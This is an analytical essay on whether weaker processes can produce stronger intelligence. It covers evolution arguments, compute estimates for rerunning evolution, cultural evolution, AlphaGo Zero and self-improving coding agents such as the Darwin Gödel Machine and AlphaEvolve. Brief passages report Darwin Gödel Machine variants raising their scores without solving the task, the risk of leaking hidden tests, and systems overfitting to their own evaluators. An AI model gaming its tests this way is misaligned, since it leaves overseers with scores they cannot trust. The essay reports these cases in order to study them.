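A mathematical model can show that selection would work with a suitable score, but not that any real process has had one. Biological evolution apparently had one, since it began with organisms that had no nervous systems and eventually produced people, without a designer who understood what was being built. In a footnote to *The Singularity*, Chalmers says that evolution might count as an indirect case of less intelligent systems creating more intelligent ones.

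Evolution is an indirect case because no animal designs its offspring. Mutation and reproduction supply the candidates, and survival acts as an acceptance test. This test misses many useful mutations, since one can disappear when its first carrier dies young. I. J. Good's chain of machines requires more than evolution does, because each machine has to design its successor deliberately.

### From evolution to artificial intelligence

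Chalmers turns the history of life into an argument about AI:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, people can produce AI of that level before long.
3. So they will, unless something such as a disaster or a decision to stop prevents it.

"Before long" means within centuries. The argument for the second premise is that evolution had no foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to get the same result much faster. Chalmers also suggests adding "mechanically and non-miraculously" to both premises. Anyone who thinks that evolution needed supernatural help or extraordinary luck must then reject the first premise. Ewert, who denies that natural selection could have produced the mind, would reject it.

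In his later reply to critics, Chalmers still took the evolutionary argument seriously but gave it a secondary role, behind the argument that people could copy a human brain in software. One reason was that hundreds of millions of years of evolution involve far more complexity than the brain they produced, and perhaps no computer could match that complexity. Chalmers answered that artificial evolution doesn't have to repeat that history and may reach intelligence by another route, but he had no decisive argument that this would be feasible within centuries. His other reason was an objection about luck.

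### Why our existence says little about the odds

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence*, compare two possibilities. In the first, small improvements lead smoothly from simple nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life eventually have intelligent inhabitants. In the second, only one such planet in $10^{1000}$ does. In both cases, everyone who asks how intelligence evolved lives on a planet where it did, so living on such a planet is poor evidence that they are common.

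Despite this objection, the evolutionary case still refutes the claim that a less capable process can never produce a more capable system, because a single success is enough, even a very lucky one. The objection matters for how often such a process succeeds, and so for whether engineers could expect to repeat that success.

Engineers also don't have to repeat all of evolution's luck. A chance of one in $10^{1000}$ is about the chance of guessing 3,300 coin flips correctly. Evolution would have had to guess blindly, but people can study the brains that resulted. In that case, however, they would be learning from an intelligent system that already exists, and evolution would be no evidence that blind search can find one.

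How much we can infer from our own existence depends on a disputed rule of reasoning. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of some class of observers, such as all intelligent beings. Under the self-indication assumption, your existence also favours hypotheses on which more observers exist.

Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Before you see your room number, self-sampling makes heads and tails equally likely, while self-indication makes tails 100 times as likely. You then learn that your number is between 1 and 10, which would be true of everybody after heads but only 1% of people after tails. Under self-sampling, heads becomes 100 times as likely as tails. Under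 self-indication, this evidence for heads cancels the initial 100-to-1 odds for tails, so the two are equally likely.

If the universe is large enough for intelligence to arise somewhere whether its evolution is easy or hard, self-sampling doesn't change the odds between the two. Self-indication multiplies the odds in favour of easy evolution by $10^{1000}$, which would outweigh all the biological evidence even if that evidence made hard evolution a trillion trillion times more likely.

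Chalmers is fairly sympathetic to self-indication, but it is hard to trust a rule that settles a question about biology almost regardless of the biology. The rule also has the strange consequence that if you give any positive probability to a universe with infinitely many observers like you, you become certain that you live in one. It is safer to ask what the evidence shows under self-sampling.

### Octopuses, crows and the timing of evolution

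The selection effect guarantees that people will find intelligence among their own ancestors, but not anywhere else. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny wormlike animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools and deceive one another about hidden food. Without training, a crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

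If the step from primitive nervous systems to such abilities were extremely improbable, we wouldn't expect to see it on several separate branches of the evolutionary tree. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the evidence counts against this step being very difficult. Chalmers agrees that observer effects don't cancel this evidence.

However, all these animals inherited nervous systems from the same ancestor, and that ancestor may have been extraordinarily lucky. Similarly, eyes evolved in many lineages, but all of them use proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. An octopus brain may also work in a way that could never be extended to human-level thought, much as a chess program can't be extended to other subjects. No second species on Earth has reached the human level, but this is weak evidence about how difficult the final step to that level is, because the first species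 to reach it may take over the niche, as people did.

The date at which people appeared provides a different kind of evidence. A step in evolution is "hard" if it would take longer, on average, than a planet can support life. On the rare planets that complete *n* hard steps in sequence, the chance of finishing by time *t* is proportional to $t^n$. Earth will probably remain habitable for roughly another 1.1 billion years, so intelligence took about 80% of the available time. With one hard step, 80% of successful planets would finish this early, compared with $0.8^7$, or 21%, with seven steps and about 1% with twenty.

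A path with hundreds of hard steps is therefore very unlikely. The model also implies that at most one hard step has probably occurred in the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. But it barely constrains how hard each step was. Among planets where intelligence evolved, a step that normally takes ten billion years and one that normally takes a trillion would take similar amounts of time, because planets where they took longer never produced intelligence. One or two steps of almost any difficulty therefore remain possible. Shulman and Bostrom reach a mixed verdict on self-sampling, finding perhaps moderate support for the view that intelligence is not exceedingly hard to evolve.

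### The cost of running evolution again

If evolution didn't depend on extreme luck, a large enough computer could in principle repeat it. Shulman and Bostrom estimate the computing power needed from the number of neurons in the world. They assume $10^{19}$ insects with $10^5$ neurons each, then multiply by ten to include other animals, which gives $10^{25}$ neurons. They calculate that simulating a billion years of these neurons in one year would take between $10^{31}$ and $10^{44}$ arithmetic operations per second. The range is wide mainly because it is uncertain how much detail a simulated neuron needs. The lower end looks too low even on their own figures, because their least demanding neuron model needs about one operation per second, which gives a total of $10^{34}$.

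*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates the total number of operations animals with neurons have performed, rather than the number per second. TAI stands for transformative AI, which is roughly AI that would change the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Animals with neurons have existed for about $10^{16}$ seconds. Cotra assumes that for most of this time about $10^{21}$ animals were alive, each performing about 10,000 operations per second, as many as a nematode worm. Multiplying these figures gives about $10^{41}$ operations.

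In their draft *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt start with the energy the Earth has received from the Sun and estimate how much computation it could have powered if every organism were as efficient as a human brain or a human body. They treat the results as upper bounds because most organisms are probably less efficient.

| Estimate | Basis | Total operations |
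|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom, converted from a one-year run | Neurons in all animals | $3 \times 10^{38}$ to $3 \times 10^{51}$ |
| Cotra | Nematode-like animals | $10^{41}$ |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, body | Sunlight | at most $2 \times 10^{40}$ |
| Ahuja and Schmidt, brain | Sunlight | at most $6 \times 10^{40}$ |

A computer that performs $10^{18}$ operations per second would need about three quadrillion years to perform $10^{41}$ operations. If only one planet in a million produced intelligence, a faithful rerun of evolution would need about a million attempts on average to produce it.

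These totals cover brains but not their environment, which evolution did not have to simulate. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects to how the estimate handles the computation needed to simulate that environment. *Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines* also argues that Cotra's figure may be far too low. A reader commenting on Sempere's essay replied that the training might consist of fairly simple games played for an enormously long time, in which case the environment would add little computation, but nobody knows whether simple games would be enough.

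There are also reasons to expect that much less computation would be enough. Natural selection favored resistance to parasites and many other things besides intelligence, and it kept producing mutations that had always been lethal. Shulman and Bostrom say that avoiding such waste might reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that they have no good basis for choosing between these numbers. Cotra compares evolution with AlphaStar, a program that learned the video game StarCraft II. Its training took about $10^{23}$ operations, which she estimates is less than all animal brains together perform in one second. AlphaStar played better than almost all human players, although it began by imitating human games. If training were no more efficient than evolution, it should have been no more capable than the first jellyfish-like animals.

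Cotra thinks there is about a 90% chance that $10^{41}$ operations or fewer would be enough to train transformative AI with the methods of 2020. But she gives the total computation done by evolution a weight of only 10% in her overall estimate, because she expects methods that need less computation to work. Blindly rerunning evolution is therefore a poor plan for building AI. Evolution's total is useful mainly as a rough upper limit on the computation needed, and only if intelligence didn't need extraordinary luck to evolve.

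### Cumulative culture

Human abilities have also grown much faster than human brains have changed. A student can learn calculus in a year, although mathematicians took many generations to develop it, and nobody born 30,000 years ago could have worked it out alone. The review *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* describes human culture as cumulative because people preserve, recombine and add to useful changes until they have techniques that no individual could have created.

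People don't always understand the techniques they pass on. Manioc, a root that can contain dangerous amounts of cyanide, needs several stages of preparation. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* cites research on communities that carry out these stages without knowing what some of them are for.

*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* reports an experiment with French university students that tested whether a technique can improve without anybody understanding it. Each participant moved weights along a wheel's four spokes to make it roll down a sloping track as fast as possible. Participants were arranged in chains of five and had five attempts each. Everyone after the first person in a chain could see the previous person's last two wheels and their speeds. Afterwards, each participant looked at ten pairs of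 wheels and predicted which wheel in each pair would be faster.

In 14 such chains, the average speed on the last attempt rose from about 124 metres per hour for the first participants to 146 for the fifth. The fastest possible wheel reached about 154. Scores on the prediction test didn't improve, averaging 4.6 out of 10 for the first participants and 4.5 for the fifth.

In another 14 chains, participants could also pass on a written theory of how the wheel worked. Their wheels improved at about the same rate. Two factors were relevant, how close the weights are to the axle and where the wheel's centre of mass is, and most of the theories were wrong or covered only one of them. Participants who received a theory about one factor understood that factor better and the other one worse, apparently because the theory narrowed the range of wheels they tried.

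So a group can improve a design by measuring the results and copying what worked. But the students' search was guided by useful intuitions about where to put the weights, and with only two factors to get right, they were never far from a good wheel. The evidence on whether understanding helps is also mixed. According to *Negative observational learning might play a limited role in the cultural evolution*, another study with the same set-up found that understanding did help the wheels improve. Understanding is probably most useful when circumstances change, since somebody who doesn't know why a technique works can't easily adapt it to new materials.

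The wheel improved along the chain of students, even though the fifth student was no cleverer than the first. Cultural progress is likewise largely an improvement in the tools, methods and written knowledge that each generation inherits. An AI agent could similarly produce a more capable successor by passing on better tools and notes, without changing its base model.

### AlphaGo Zero

In the board game Go, programs have far outplayed the people who wrote them. In 2016, the AI company DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the leading professional Lee Sedol four games to one. AlphaGo had learned partly from records of human games. In 2017, DeepMind published a successor, AlphaGo Zero, which learned without them. It started with the rules of Go and a neural network with random weights, so its first moves were random.

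The network looks at a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. The program then trains by playing against itself:

1. Before each move, it runs a search of 1,600 steps through possible continuations, using the network to decide which ones to explore.
2. It chooses its move according to how often the search explored each option.
3. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner.
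4. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's choices and its estimates come closer to the actual results.

For each position, training reduces the quantity

$$(z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a,$$

together with a small penalty on large weights. Here *z* is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, *v* is the network's estimate of the result, $p_a$ is the probability it gave to move *a*, and $\pi_a$ is the share of the search that went to that move. If the network gave a move a probability of 5% but the search spent half its effort on it, training pushes the 5% towards 50%.

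Search makes the improvement possible. A network plays much better when it searches ahead than when it picks a move without searching, so it can learn from the moves it chooses with search. The improved network then guides a better search. In DeepMind's ratings, the final version scored 5,185 with search, while its network alone scored 3,055. By the usual formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search.

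AlphaGo Zero also had an acceptance test. A newly trained network replaced the current one only if it won more than 55% of 400 games between them. An equally strong network would pass about 2% of the time. A later version, AlphaZero, dropped the test and kept updating a single network.

AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by playing 4.9 million games against itself, then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. A larger network, trained for 40 days, won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, a stronger earlier version.

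Nobody at DeepMind could play Go as well as AlphaGo Zero, so its makers were less capable than the program at the task it learned. But they remained far more capable than it at designing programs. Its learning method, search and network structure stayed as people had written them, so it improved at Go without becoming any better at improving itself.

Beating earlier versions also doesn't make a program better against every opponent. Researchers later trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, a very strong Go program that learned in a similar way. It found a flaw in how KataGo evaluates certain encircled groups of stones, which a human amateur also exploited to win 14 of 15 games. Such positions had rarely come up in KataGo's games against itself.

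### Self-play outside games

Go is unusually well suited to this method. The rules are fixed and exact, so a computer can play millions of games without contact with the outside world. Every finished game has a definite winner, which the computer can determine with almost no computation. The opponent is always about as strong as the player, so even a beginner wins often enough to learn from the results.

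Some problems outside games share these features or can be restated so that they do. In 2022, DeepMind's AlphaTensor treated the search for faster ways to multiply matrices (tables of numbers) as a single-player game. A computer can check any such method exactly. For 4×4 matrices, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, AlphaTensor found a method that needs 47 multiplications, down from 49 for the best method known before.

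AlphaProof, which DeepMind announced in 2024, applied similar training to mathematical proofs. It trained by trying to prove or disprove a large collection of statements in the proof-checking language Lean. It solved three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated them into Lean. It took up to three days on some problems, whereas human contestants have nine hours for all six.

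The Absolute Zero Reasoner (2025) also generated its own exercises. A single language model wrote short programming puzzles and tried to solve them, and ordinary software checked the answers by running the programs. Training rewarded the model most for writing puzzles that it could solve only occasionally, which kept them close to the limit of its ability. The model improved on separate tests of programming and mathematics, although it had already learned a great deal from human text before this training.

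Like Levin's search, all these systems depend on answers that a computer can check. Medical advice has no such checker. A developer can have another language model choose the better of two answers, but the system can then also score well by learning to produce answers that model overrates.

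## Experiments in which AI systems evolve programs and train models

AlphaGo Zero could not change its own learning method. A system built on a language model can write code, so it can edit its own program or the code that trains another model. Several research groups have tried this since 2025, using automatic tests to see which edits help.

An agent can edit its scaffold, the code around its base model, without changing the model itself. Improving the model usually means training it, which can take weeks on expensive hardware.

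A successor in Good's chain of machines should do better both on the tests used to select it and on other tasks, and it should be better at making the next successor. It should also outperform the base model that proposed the changes, because a strong system that builds a weaker one doesn't continue the chain.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replace the Gödel machine's proofs with programming tests. Their first coding agent is deliberately simple. Its base model can run commands and use an editor that only displays or overwrites whole files.

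The system keeps an archive of agents, which at first contains only this one. It then makes 80 new agents, each in the following way:

1. The system picks a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement, written like a request to a programmer.
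3. The parent, running on the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, carries out the request on a copy of its own code.
4. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, whatever its score.

The chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(a-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n},$$

where *a* is the agent's success rate and *n* is the number of its offspring that can still edit code. An agent that solves half its tasks and has no offspring has a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of a childless agent that solves a fifth of them. After nine working offspring its weight has fallen to 0.05, and the system picks the two about equally often.

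A new agent doesn't have to beat its parent to be kept. This is useful because a change that lowers the score at first can still lead to a better agent. In one run, two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their parents, so a rule that accepted only improvements would have rejected both.

Testing uses the most resources, so weak agents get less of it. In the main experiment, every new agent attempts 10 tasks, and those that can still edit code attempt 50 more. Only an agent that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the best two in the archive attempts another 140.

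### Scores, methods and cost

The main experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, each with hidden tests that check the agent's fix. The best agent in the archive solved 50.0% of its tasks, compared with 20.0% for the first agent.

A second experiment used Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. The score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used to compare agents, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. A lower score on the full benchmark is normal for an agent that scored highest among many candidates. The full-benchmark scores are better evidence of the successor's improvement on unseen tasks, because most of that benchmark was new to the system.

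The changes were ones a programmer might try. The system modified its editor to show selected lines and replace a single piece of text. It also began to make several attempts at a task, take earlier attempts into account, and have a model choose the best result. If a model solves a problem on 30% of its attempts, five independent attempts have an 83% chance of including a correct one. A scaffold that always recognised the correct attempt would therefore raise the success rate to 83% without any change to the model, but it would not help with a problem that the model never solves.

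Extra attempts also use more computing, and the better agents cost more to run than the first one, so part of the gain may come from spending more on each task. Since capability is defined as performance with stated resources, a fair comparison would give the first agent the same larger budget.

One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about \$22,000. The model that proposed improvements had access to the hidden tests and could have leaked the answers through its proposals, but Zhang and colleagues inspected the changes and found no sign of this. In a separate experiment, some variants did raise their scores without solving the task.

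### How much self-modification contributed

To find out which parts of the design mattered, the team removed them one at a time.

| Version of the system | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| First agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| No archive: only the latest working agent survives | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| No self-modification: the first agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
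| The highest-scoring agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |

Without an archive, one bad change handicaps every later agent, and the search made almost no progress. The version without self-modification is more relevant to Good's argument. In it, the first agent writes all the changes, however good the later agents become. It still gained 19 points on SWE-bench, compared with 30 for the full system, so most of the improvement didn't require a better agent to write the changes.

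The other 11 points suggest that better agents were also better at making changes. So does the share of new agents that could still edit code, which was 51.3% in the full system and 32.5% when the first agent made every change. Both runs made the same number of agents, but the full run cost more than twice as much as the run without self-modification, which cost about \$10,000. Three runs of the full system on Polyglot averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its result there was repeatable, but nobody made the same check on SWE-bench.

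### A better scaffold or a better model

The system could edit only the agent's own code. The base model's weights never changed, and neither did the rules for choosing parents, maintaining the archive and testing agents, or the instructions for the model that proposed improvements.

A scaffold can be useful to other base models. Zhang and colleagues took the best agent from the SWE-bench run and replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with other models:

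| Base model | First scaffold | Evolved scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored slightly below its predecessor's 20.0% with the first scaffold, but with the evolved scaffold it outperformed the model for which that scaffold had evolved. A good scaffold can therefore bring out abilities that a newer model already has.

The improvements from the Polyglot run, in which o3-mini solved the tasks and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the changes, carried over less well to other models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33.3% of the full benchmark in the evolved agent, compared with 32.0% in the first agent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose from 35.6% to 36.8%. The team counts these results as evidence that the improvements generalise, but the evidence is weak because the gains are only about one point.

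The choice of model also mattered. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 32.0% of Polyglot in the original scaffold, while o3-mini solved only 30.7% after 80 rounds of scaffold changes, so replacing the model would have raised the score slightly more than the whole search did. The final agent therefore did no better on Polyglot than the model that had proposed its code did in the original scaffold.

The agents also improved on benchmarks that weren't used to select them. The agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 28.9% of Polyglot, twice the first agent's score and nearly as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. The agent evolved on Polyglot improved less on SWE-bench, from 20.0% to 24.5%.

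### Flaws in SWE-bench Verified

Zhang and colleagues chose SWE-bench Verified because people had checked that its problems were solvable. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September 2026 on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

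Neither flaw by itself explains the rise from 20% to 50%. Faulty tests affect the first agent and its successors alike, and all of them used the same base model, so any memorized repairs were available to all of them. But the flaws make the rise harder to interpret. If the model has partly memorized a published repair, it may need only a better editing tool to apply it, and that tool would then help much less on a problem that nobody has solved. The Polyglot results therefore matter more, because those exercises are less widely used and less likely to be in the training data.

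### Choosing parents by their descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine is based on the assumption that an agent which solves more programming tasks will also be better at improving its own code. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* and found that it often fails. In the Darwin Gödel Machine and another system that selects by score, the measure used to choose parent agents had a correlation of only 0.27 to 0.44 with long-term success at self-improvement.

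Their own system scores a potential parent by the share of attempted tests that the agent and all its descendants have passed. Suppose agent A passes 12 of 20 tests and its descendants pass 8 of 40, while agent B passes 8 of 20 and its descendants pass 28 of 40. A does better individually, but B and its descendants together have passed 60% of their tests, compared with 33% for A and its descendants, so the system is more likely to pick B as the next parent. This measure had correlations of 0.78 and 0.63 with long-term success on the two benchmarks.

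The Huxley-Gödel Machine also separates making agents from testing them. The Darwin Gödel Machine puts each new agent through a fixed series of tests, even if the agent fails the early ones. The Huxley-Gödel Machine assigns one task at a time, usually to agents that have done well, and can return to an older agent if newer ones do poorly. At the end it chooses the agent with the highest success rate by a cautious estimate, which prevents an agent from winning because of a few lucky results.

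Wang and colleagues prove that a system with access to the true long-term value of every family could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent's score matters, that tests are repeatable, and that searching for proofs uses no resources. The real system can only estimate long-term value from past tests, so none of the Gödel machine's guarantees apply to it.

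On SWE-bench Verified, its best agent scored 56.67%, compared with 53.33% and 50% for the two earlier systems, and it used less than half the allocated processor time. The percentages are consistent with a set of 60 tasks, which would make its lead over the better earlier system only two tasks. The saving in processor time is therefore more convincing than the difference in scores.

The search had used GPT-5 mini and SWE-bench Verified. For a stricter test, the team gave the resulting scaffold a stronger model, GPT-5, and tested it on SWE-bench Lite, another subset of the original SWE-bench. The scaffold matched the best officially checked agent designed by people. This is good evidence that an automatic search can design a scaffold about as well as experts can, though part of the score is due to GPT-5.

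### Making the improvement procedure editable

Getting better at a task helps an agent edit its own code if the task is programming, but not if it is judging poetry. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore makes the procedure that proposes improvements part of the editable program. A hyperagent contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself. The base models' weights did not change, and in the main experiments people still set the rules for choosing which agents to modify and for testing them.

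On Polyglot the new system did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine, improving from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark. It was more useful on tasks outside programming, such as predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper. Over five runs, its best agents had a median accuracy of 71% on unseen papers. The original Darwin Gödel Machine scored 0%. A version that people had adapted to the task scored 59%, but the difference from 71% was not statistically significant.

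The starting score on this task was also 0%, but only because the first agent gave its answers in the wrong format. Random guessing would have scored about 50%, so the rise from 0% to 71% greatly overstates how much the agents improved at judging papers.

Another task was to write reward functions, which score a robot's behavior as it learns. During the search, agents wrote rewards that taught a simulated four-legged robot to walk. In the final test, they had to write one that made it raise its body as high as possible. The best agents usually got the robot to jump, while those from the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine often got it only to stand tall. The skill had carried over to a different goal, although the difference in median scores was again not significant.

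The same team measured the ability to improve separately from the ability to do a task. They froze meta agents that had developed on paper review and robot rewards, then gave each one 50 attempts to produce a good grader of mathematical olympiad solutions, a task none of them had worked on before.

| What came from the earlier runs | Gain in grading accuracy after 50 attempts |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 points |
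| Task agent only | 10 points |
| Meta agent only | 62 points |
| Both | 63 points |

The transferred meta agent accounts for nearly all the gain, so the system had become better at making improvements, at least in this setting. Some of what the system had learned is visible in its code. One meta agent had added a record of scores across generations, and another kept notes on what had worked. In one note, it wrote that an agent from generation 55 was accurate but "too harsh", while one from generation 64 was better balanced, and suggested combining them.

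But here too the graders started at 0% because of the format of their answers, and fixing that may account for much of the gain. The advantage also faded with time. When the system could keep modifying its meta agent for 200 iterations, it reached 64% starting from the transferred hyperagents and 61% starting from scratch, which is not a significant difference. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish accelerating or unlimited improvement.

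Starting from a good human-designed grader and a transferred meta agent, the search also raised accuracy on the full grading benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%.

### Sharing experience between agents

When each agent descends from a single parent, a useful tool found on one branch doesn't reach the others unless they invent it again. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) instead selects two parents at a time and gives each one the other's code changes, failures and test records before it edits itself. The selection rule favours high scores, with a smaller bonus for agents that solve different tasks from the rest.

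They compared this with a system modelled on the Darwin Gödel Machine, letting each make 60 agents for SWE-bench Verified and 40 for Polyglot. Sharing raised the best score from 56.7% to 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified and from 68.3% to 88.3% on Polyglot. Of nine important tools that appeared during the SWE-bench runs, the best agent with sharing had eight and the best agent without it had five. The system without sharing also produced the other four, but on branches that died out.

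The comparison between the two search methods is fair because both used the same models for the same share of the run. The rise within each run is harder to interpret. The agents on SWE-bench started at 20.0% with Claude Haiku 4.5 and switched to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the last third of the search, so some of the increase to 71.0% probably came from the new model, which people had trained. For the same reason, the evolved agent's lead on Polyglot over the best human-designed agent, which scored 52.0% with GPT-5, doesn't show that the evolved scaffold is better.

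Polyglot was meant to provide unseen tasks, since the search used ten exercises and the final test used 50 others. The published score of 88.3% equals 53 out of 60 and is impossible in a single pass through 50 tasks, so it may include the original ten, which would change the result by only a few points. The evolved scaffolds also helped other GPT and Claude models perform better, which suggests that the scaffolds contain generally useful tools and not just adjustments to one model.

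Sharing also made repairs easier. Weng and colleagues put faults into five agents' code and counted the rounds each system needed to fix them. The average was 1.4 with sharing and 5 without. With sharing, however, the faulty agent could consult a healthy relative, so the test is better evidence of the value of a working example than of skill at self-improvement.

### How far scaffold changes can go

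Researchers keep finding more efficient ways to search. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) uses a pool of informative failures to give each edit better evidence without extra tests. According to *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026), the Red Queen Gödel Machine evolves a reviewer along with the coding agent, so the system also improves part of its own evaluation. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools while working on a problem.

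All these methods still depend on what the base model can do. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) describes 13 rounds of changes to the scaffold of a small model with four billion parameters. The success rate on 48 development tasks rose from 15.6% to 22.5% in the first three rounds. The system kept ten changes in all. By removing components, the researchers found that four of the ten produced the improvement: a file of lessons from earlier failures and three changes to tools.

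The same log shows that such scores can easily change for other reasons. One version of the scaffold scored 30.5% when the model could read up to 131,000 word pieces at once. The same version scored 26.9% after the researchers doubled this limit. This drop is larger than the gain from some of the changes the system had kept.

### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) evolves programs, including some for training Gemini, its own base model. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs and uses language models to modify some of the better ones. An evaluator, which the user usually supplies, then scores the new programs. This scoring serves as natural selection, but the changes are informed guesses by the language models rather than random mutations.

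AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, from 1969. Ordinary algebra shows that the new method is correct for all such matrices, so there is no doubt about whether the result will generalise to unseen tasks. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists other applications of AlphaEvolve, including scheduling work in data centres and designing computer circuits.

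In its report on AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind says that the system also found a better way to divide up the large matrix multiplications used in training Gemini. This made the multiplications 23% faster on average and reduced total training time by 1%. The two figures imply that these multiplications took up only about 5% of training time, so speeding them up further could not have saved more than that.

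AlphaEvolve, which runs on Gemini models, has contributed to the training of Gemini. Its contribution makes training cheaper, but it makes the trained model more capable only if the developer spends the savings on more training. It would take about 70 successive savings of 1% to halve the cost of a training run. Google DeepMind's staff chose the problem, wrote the evaluator and decided what to train, so AlphaEvolve improved one component of a process that they controlled.

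Writing an evaluator can be difficult. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve, reports that these users spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led the system to valid solutions. Their early scoring rules often left out requirements that they noticed only when they saw the results. The language model is easier to replace than the evaluator. *CodeEvolve* (2025), a public system that can run on freely available models, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

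### Agents that train other models

In the remaining experiments, an agent controls post-training, which adapts a model that has already learned from a large body of text. *EvoMaster* (2026) includes a small example in which an agent had to improve a four-billion-parameter model's score on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. After the agent's first attempt, the model copied the instructions and gave no answers. The agent noticed this and changed the format of the training examples, and the model eventually scored 30.13%.

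GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would score 25% on average. The final score has a standard error of 2.17 points, so the trained model was probably better than guessing, but not by much. The agent had usefully repaired a faulty training procedure, but the trained model was still far less capable than the model running the agent.

*A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Amazon that post-trained a 30-billion-parameter model from Nvidia's Nemotron family to do well in a public competition on logic puzzles. No person intervened between the initial set-up and the final submission. Human teams in the competition had started from the same base model.

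The system worked in four rounds. In each, eight identical agents copied the same training code, which people had checked beforehand. One left it unchanged to measure how much results varied by chance. The others each tried a different kind of change, such as a new mixture of training data or a different learning schedule. Another agent then compared the results and wrote instructions for the next round. The agents kept no memories between rounds and started each one from the original code, so only the instructions carried over.

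The team had first tried dividing the work among specialist agents, with one preparing data, another training the model and a third evaluating it. This failed because each agent built on the others' unfinished work, so errors accumulated and nobody could tell which change had caused a result.

| Round | Score on the system's own tests | Score on the public leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 |
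| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The final model placed eighth among about 4,000 entries, one point behind the best. In the third round, the system's score on its own tests rose nine points, but its leaderboard score barely changed. The agents had found ways to raise the score on equation puzzles, which had looked like the main weakness, but this didn't help on the competition's puzzles. The system then changed its instructions to allow changes that lowered its own test score if they might raise the leaderboard score. This is an example of the drift that can occur when a system improves against a limited test, and it was visible only because the leaderboard provided a second test.

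Shi and colleagues regard the change of strategy as a discovery by the system, because it revised its view of what counted as evidence. But people had already told the agents, in permanent rules, to treat the leaderboard as authoritative and a gap between the two scores as a warning. The agents did identify the puzzles that caused the gap and find a better training recipe, but they didn't have to work out for themselves that their own tests might mislead them.

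The leaderboard isn't a clean test on unseen tasks either, because the system used its scores after each round to decide what to try next and may have adapted to those particular puzzles. The experiment was also a single run with one base model and one competition, and the last step, from 0.85 to 0.86, may be partly luck.

The same system has post-trained Nemotron models with 120 billion and 550 billion parameters, so it can operate at that scale. However, there are no human results to compare these models with.

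The experiment also didn't test whether the trained model was better at training models. Shi and colleagues don't name the model that ran the agents, and they compare the trained model only with other entries in the competition, so we can't tell whether it outperformed the model that proposed the changes. The new Nemotron model never took over the agents' work. Each round used the same kind of agent to improve the same starting model, whereas in Good's chain the improved model would design the next one.

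## What AI developers report about AI building AI

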